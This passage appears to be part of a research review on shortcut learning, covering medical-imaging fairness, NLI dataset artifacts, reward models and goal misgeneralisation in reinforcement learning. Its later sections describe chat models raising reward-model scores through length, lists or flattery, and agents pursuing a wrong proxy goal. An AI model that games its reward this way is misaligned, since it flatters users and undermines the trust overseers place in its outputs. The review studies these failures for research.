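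The same experiment shows that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it, because its last layer need not use the information. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Separation averaged 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 24 times as much, 0.0384, for those trained on the biased data.

Networks can also encode an attribute for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can tell men from women in CheXpert chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.98, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Some types of image contain more information about an attribute than others. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict sex and reached a similar AUC on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina.

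*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier studies in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet. It concludes that the diagnostic networks learned a racial shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. The result for enlarged hearts seems to conflict with this, but ShorT detects whether a shortcut is present and does not measure its strength.

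The acne result, from a model for skin conditions, is the hardest to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and the odds of a positive prediction changed by a factor of about two per decade of age. Yet the model's unfairness did not correlate significantly with how strongly it encoded age. Brown and colleagues infer that the unfairness has a different main cause, perhaps how acne looks on older skin or the quality of the labels. I would treat that conclusion as tentative, because they counted a correlation of 0.22 as a sign of a shortcut for effusion but did not count 0.18 as one for acne.

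Because age can be legitimate evidence, Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. Users of ShorT therefore also have to decide what counts as a considerable improvement. A positive result shows that unfairness depends on the encoding of age, but finding out what led the network to use age requires a comparison such as the one between the three effusion datasets.

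### Moving to another hospital

If a network relies on a link between age and disease that holds only at one hospital, a correction that works there may fail elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), largely the team behind *Change is Hard*, tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnoses, four attributes and six training methods, and compared how often the networks wrongly cleared sick patients in different groups.

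With ordinary training, this rate differed by up to 30 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Gaps between the sexes tend to be smaller. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites a study on CheXpert in which the share of sick patients that the model detected varied by 6 points across sexes, 23 across races and 27 across age groups.

Yang and colleagues found that networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations ranging from 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax to 0.82 for age and "no finding". They conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. ShorT gives stronger evidence on this point because it changes the encoding on purpose, whereas the networks Yang and colleagues studied differed in general training settings, which can affect encoding and error rates separately. A gap can also arise from a sound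 use of age. If a disease is rare among the young, a network that estimates everyone's risk correctly may still flag a smaller share of the young patients who have it than of the older ones. Yang and colleagues found a related conflict for "no finding", where networks with more equal error rates tended to differ more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes.

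The gaps may also arise because some groups' images are harder to read, which a comparison with doctors can test. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a chest X-ray model had consistently larger gaps than board-certified radiologists. How hard the images are for humans therefore cannot explain the model's whole gap, although an image that is easy for a radiologist may still be hard for a model.

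At the home hospital, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and DANN, an adversarial method that removes group information from the features, could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC at home generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. The correlation between the gap at home and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where networks that were fairer at home tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

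The gap at a new hospital is the gap at home plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error:

$$\text{gap}_{new}=\text{gap}_{home}+(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$$

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the increases in each group's error rate when the model is used on a new dataset. In one case, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at nearly equal rates on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A correction made on the original dataset targets the first term, the gap between groups on that dataset, but is not designed to address the second, the difference between Δ₁ and Δ₂.

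Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospitals. A proof in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* helps to explain why removing information about the attribute might help only when the network is used somewhere new. It assumes an ideal network, which encodes the attribute only if the attribute helps to predict the label once the signs of disease are known. Such a network has information to remove only if the training data contain that link, and removing it is harmless only if the test data do not. Both conditions cannot hold when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

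DINOv2's encoding of sex shows that real networks are not ideal in this sense, and the loss at the training hospital can be too small to show up in AUC. Yang and colleagues' results are still what one would expect if networks had learned local links between demographics and disease. But the results do not isolate that cause, because a new hospital also differs in equipment, patients and labelling.

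### Cancer slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, in which they see no obvious signs of a patient's race or age. In December 2025, Shih-Yen Lin, Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports Medicine* that AI models for this task were nevertheless less accurate for some groups. Caruso describes the study for Harvard Medical School in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. The team tested four models on slides from many institutions, covering 20 types of cancer, and found disparities by self-reported race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For instance, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

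The team proposed three causes. First, some groups supplied fewer slides. Second, some cancers are less common in certain groups, so a model has fewer examples from those groups to learn from. Third, the models may detect molecular differences, such as the effects of a mutation, and use them as signs of a cancer type, which fails in groups where the mutation is rarer.

Sample size cannot be the only cause, because some gaps remained when groups had comparable numbers of slides. The other two causes are harder to separate. Two groups can have the same number of slides overall but very different numbers for a particular cancer, so the second cause may be a shortage of examples within a single diagnosis. It may also be a spurious correlation, if the model learns that a cancer is unlikely in patients of a certain group. Testing the third cause would require comparing patients who have the same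 cancer and belong to the same group but differ in the mutation.

The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, adds a contrastive term to the training loss that teaches the model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that this cut the disparities by around 88%, while *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says "up to 88.5%", which would make it a best case. Either way, changing the training removed much of the problem without a new, more representative dataset, as group DRO did on Waterbirds. Richer pretraining may also help. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study in which larger foundation models partly reduced such disparities.

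However, FAIR-Path's success doesn't show what caused the original gap. Its extra term has two effects, and one of them, better separation of cancer types, could help a neglected group even if the original model never used demographics. A gap can also shrink because the favoured group does worse, so an 88% reduction means little without each group's accuracy before and after.

Yu says that the models extract demographic information from the slides and rely on it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, supports the first part of that claim. It analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. The system stains and scans its slides centrally, which limits how far a model could use a hospital's staining as a stand-in for race. Averaged over organs, the study's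 networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66.

Unequal group sizes explained little of this. Balancing the demographic groups during training lowered these averages by less than 0.02. Testing within sets of similar diagnoses also lowered them by less than 0.02, except for age, where the drop was 0.022. The signal could still come from the circumstances of care as well as from the tissue. For example, doctors may biopsy different skin conditions in different groups, which would change the mix of slides from each group.

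Chen and colleagues are more careful about the second half of Yu's claim, since neither the ability to predict demographics nor a gap in accuracy proves that a diagnostic model uses demographic information. A version of ShorT could test whether the four pathology models do. Researchers would hold fixed the part of FAIR-Path that separates cancer types, vary the strength of the part that plays down demographic differences, and see whether the accuracy gaps change with that strength.

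## Language models, reward models and agents

In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers can list every group because each picture has one label and one background. A language model learns from trillions of words, and nobody can list every property of a sentence that might correlate with a particular answer. Researchers therefore have to find the cues before they can count how often they occur. Most early work used smaller datasets with a single task.

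### Clues in sentence pairs

MultiNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For MultiNLI and SNLI, a similar large dataset, crowd workers read the first sentence, the premise, and wrote a second, the hypothesis, for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

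The classifier succeeded because the workers had habits in how they wrote each type of hypothesis. Many wrote contradictions by adding a negation such as "nobody" or "never". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some habits probably came from the instructions, where the sample entailment described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors.

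Gururangan and colleagues place the fault in the distribution of the resulting examples, none of which is wrong on its own. They warn that deleting some examples can move the fault elsewhere. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

They also tested full models separately on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and on those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They took this as evidence that the models relied heavily on the cues. But pairs without a telltale word may be harder for other reasons, and the later tests with rewritten premises showed that some full models do use the premise.

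Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar clues.

One remedy is to give less weight to training pairs that a hypothesis-only model classifies confidently. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. The gain is weak evidence that the model relies less on clues in the hypothesis, because the SNLI test set contains the same clues as the training set.

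### Word-overlap rules

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked at cues that involve both sentences. They defined three rules that predict entailment and counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one.

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Pair on which the rule fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
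| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The first rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other two are right for about 95%. The number of exceptions overstates the evidence against the rules. Of the 261 exceptions to the first rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can keep the first rule and handle those by also learning that such a negation means contradiction.

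McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half, but their accuracy on the second half was mostly below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

McCoy and colleagues found evidence that both the training set and the architecture contributed to the errors. SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure of each sentence as part of its input, did better on the second and third rules than two other models trained on the same pairs. The data therefore contained some evidence against those rules that the other two models did not use. BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swapped them, which suggests that training on MultiNLI did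 too little to make it use that distinction. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors.

A later comparison also suggests that the model affects which cues are used. In the rewriting tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa did not use the contradiction cues that BERT had learned from the same dataset.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Larger language models can pick up cues that no annotator would notice. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb-verb-name-verb. If questions about geography often share one sequence, a model might answer based on the sequence instead of the question's meaning.

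They tested this by further training OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 short statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or the country a place belongs to, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, expressing only that two things were associated. The researchers then tested the models with each fact in its own pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. They also replaced key words with their opposites or paraphrased the sentence. The table gives accuracy with the fact's own pattern, then with the pattern from another subject area.

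| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Opposite words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% / 42% | 90% / 41% | 53% / 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% / 51% | 90% / 49% | 75% / 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% / 40% | 93% / 56% | 84% / 50% |

With the original wording, changing the pattern cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Reversing the meaning of the key words had little effect as long as the pattern stayed the same. But the words still mattered to some extent, since accuracy was at most 24% when the researchers filled the familiar pattern with random words.

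Every type of fact in this training set had a single pattern, with no exceptions, as in a version of Waterbirds without minority images. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create reliance on patterns in a model already trained on trillions of words. It does not show that the models prefer patterns to meaning, because the new data did not favour either one.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with "in-domain" templates and 48% with "cross-domain" ones, while GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

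These drops are harder to interpret. The researchers counted a template as in-domain for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model that was sensitive to wording but had not linked patterns to subjects would also do better on near-copies of prompts it had already answered correctly. Shaib and colleagues add that only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026.

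### Generative and discriminative classifiers

A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the text, while a generative one learns the probability of the text given each label. The generative classifier then picks the label that best accounts for the text, allowing for how common each label is. Li, Kumar and Pathak argued in 2025 that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, mostly on evidence from images. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* and found that generative classifiers also fail when the spurious feature is highly available.

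Kasa and colleagues' most controlled experiment compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size on artificial data, where a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every dataset size. Adding irrelevant inputs brought it close to random guessing but barely affected the discriminative network. They explain that a generative classifier has to model everything about the input, including the spurious feature, while a discriminative one can ignore anything that isn't needed for classification.

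That explanation is incomplete, because an ideal discriminative classifier would also use a cue that is right 90% of the time when the core feature is noisy. Some of the excess reliance may come from the generative network's use of a single bell curve to describe each input number, which language models do not do for words. Within each label, the spurious feature has two clusters, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. If the clusters are narrow, the value typical of a label should give odds of 9 to 1 for that label, but a single bell curve with the same mean and variance gives odds of about 85 to 1.

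The experiments on text avoid this problem but compare less similar models. Kasa and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or in the style of Shakespeare, and they paired slang with positive reviews 90% of the time. When they assigned the styles at random in testing, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 scored close to zero on its worst group, while BERT scored about 27%.

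They tested two versions of GPT-2 on CivilComments, a toxic-comment dataset in which demographic mentions are the spurious feature. One version puts the label before the text and scores the whole text under each label. The other puts the label after the text and predicts it as the next word. The table gives each version's worst-group accuracy from a single run.

| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
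|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The two GPT-2 rows are the most useful comparison because both versions have the same architecture and learn to predict every word of the text. Moving the label to the end nearly doubled worst-group accuracy at 30 million parameters. Learning to model the text is therefore not enough to cause the failure, and how the classifier computes its answer also matters.

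Class imbalance alone could produce the zero in the second row, which Kasa and colleagues treat as a complete failure on the hardest group. That model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score of 0.833 match those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless, so the zero may have nothing to do with demographic cues.

### What reward models learn to prefer

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores, the model's probability that people prefer the first answer is

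$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Length, list formatting and flattery are spurious features if they tend to accompany preferred answers without making them better. If the reward model relies on one of these features, the chat model can raise its score by adding more of it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured reliance on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen that feature. A second rewrite then removed the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

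Across the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data. But both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, so they compare the model with new judges, not with the labels it learned from. Those labels are available for a sample of 2,500 training pairs, and they suggest a different explanation for each feature.

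When only one answer in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the version with more structure in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the models amplified the annotators' preference, because counting choices exaggerates a small preference. If a reward model learned exactly the 65.5% preference and the answers differed in nothing else, it would score the list higher by ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64 and so choose it in 100% of pairs. People also chose the structured version about as often as the models did, so this preference may not be a fault.

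Annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of rewritten pairs, while the new judges chose it in only 20.9%. The models did not favor jargon more than their training labels did. Jargon may often have accompanied expert answers in the training data, and the rewriting separated the two. This makes the training data the more likely source of the problem.

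The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, so the labels do not seem to have favoured long answers. This makes length the best candidate for a preference that cannot be explained by how well the feature predicts human choice. Length could still have been useful in combination with other features, or the preference could come from the language model that the developers turned into a reward model.

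The four reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature, so that the feature became a sign of a worse answer. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by about 4 or 5 for lists and flattery, but all three changes were within the margin of error. The method pushes a model away from a feature whether or not people like it, so it can overcorrect where the model already agreed with people.

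### A coin at the end of every level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a spurious feature can become a wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward.

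When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of the agent's goal, since an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the changed levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

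A few exceptions in training can change the goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. The exceptions don't have to resemble the test levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins throughout the level. More variation was needed in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using the location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

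### How many exceptions an agent needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the wrong goal perfectly loses reward only in those levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward and α is no larger than ε, this agent meets the stopping criterion. Likewise, the background-only rule on Waterbirds survives training because it is wrong on only 5% of the images.

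In experiments with three maze games, α, the share of training levels in which the wrong goal did not lead to the cheese, ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agent needed about 1% of such levels to learn the right goal when the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, and about 10% when it was the corner where the cheese usually lay. The training method was the same, so the share of exceptions alone does not determine which goal an agent learns. The corner may be easier to learn than the dish, although the games also differ in other ways.

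One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that heads for an empty corner when the reward is elsewhere has high regret, so the method gives it more levels like that. Group DRO is similar, but it needs group labels, while this method needs an estimate of the best possible reward. Using regret instead of raw reward keeps the method from concentrating on levels that no agent could solve.

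In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the levels. The strongest version, which also edited levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every tested share above zero. Without the exact calculation, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to reveal how much reward was possible.

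When there were no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some. The same limit applies to images, where reweighting cannot help if the minority groups are empty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' success with small shares of distinguishing levels does not settle the cause either, because selecting levels by regret changes the training method but works by changing the mix of levels that the agent practises on.

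### Which goal an agent picks up

When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the data cannot determine which one an agent learns. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of one agent had learned different wrong goals from the same experience. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor, which chooses moves, walked through it all 114 times it got there.

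In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. A larger study, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. Here, shape usually mattered more than colour, but the strength of the preference depended on the particular shape and colour, with a cross having the most influence and black the least.

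Most of these agents learned two goals in succession, and the first one left traces. To predict the result, Brown and Young treat the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed ceiling V. In a simplified version of their model, where training on one feature does not affect others, the value of feature i changes by

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\big(V-v_{goal}\big)$$

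where $s_i$ is the feature's salience to the network, the sum covers the goal's features, and $v_{goal}$ is the goal's value before this stage of training. If shape is twice as salient as colour, it receives 80% of the increase, even though both identify the goal perfectly. Salience here plays the role of availability.

The formula also shows how an old goal can outlast a new one. Suppose V is 4, all features are equally salient and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring". The agent then values crosses at 2 and rings at 1, so it should usually choose a black cross over a black ring, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

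Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents. Features of the first goal kept their value, and a feature shared by both goals held back learning about a new feature. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent once and used the same architecture for all of them.

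Language models bring a much longer training history to any new task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model agent moved through simple grid worlds with instructions to reach a goal. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way, but keys also influenced its route when they were useless. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Replacing the useless key with an equally visible object that has no such association would test this explanation.
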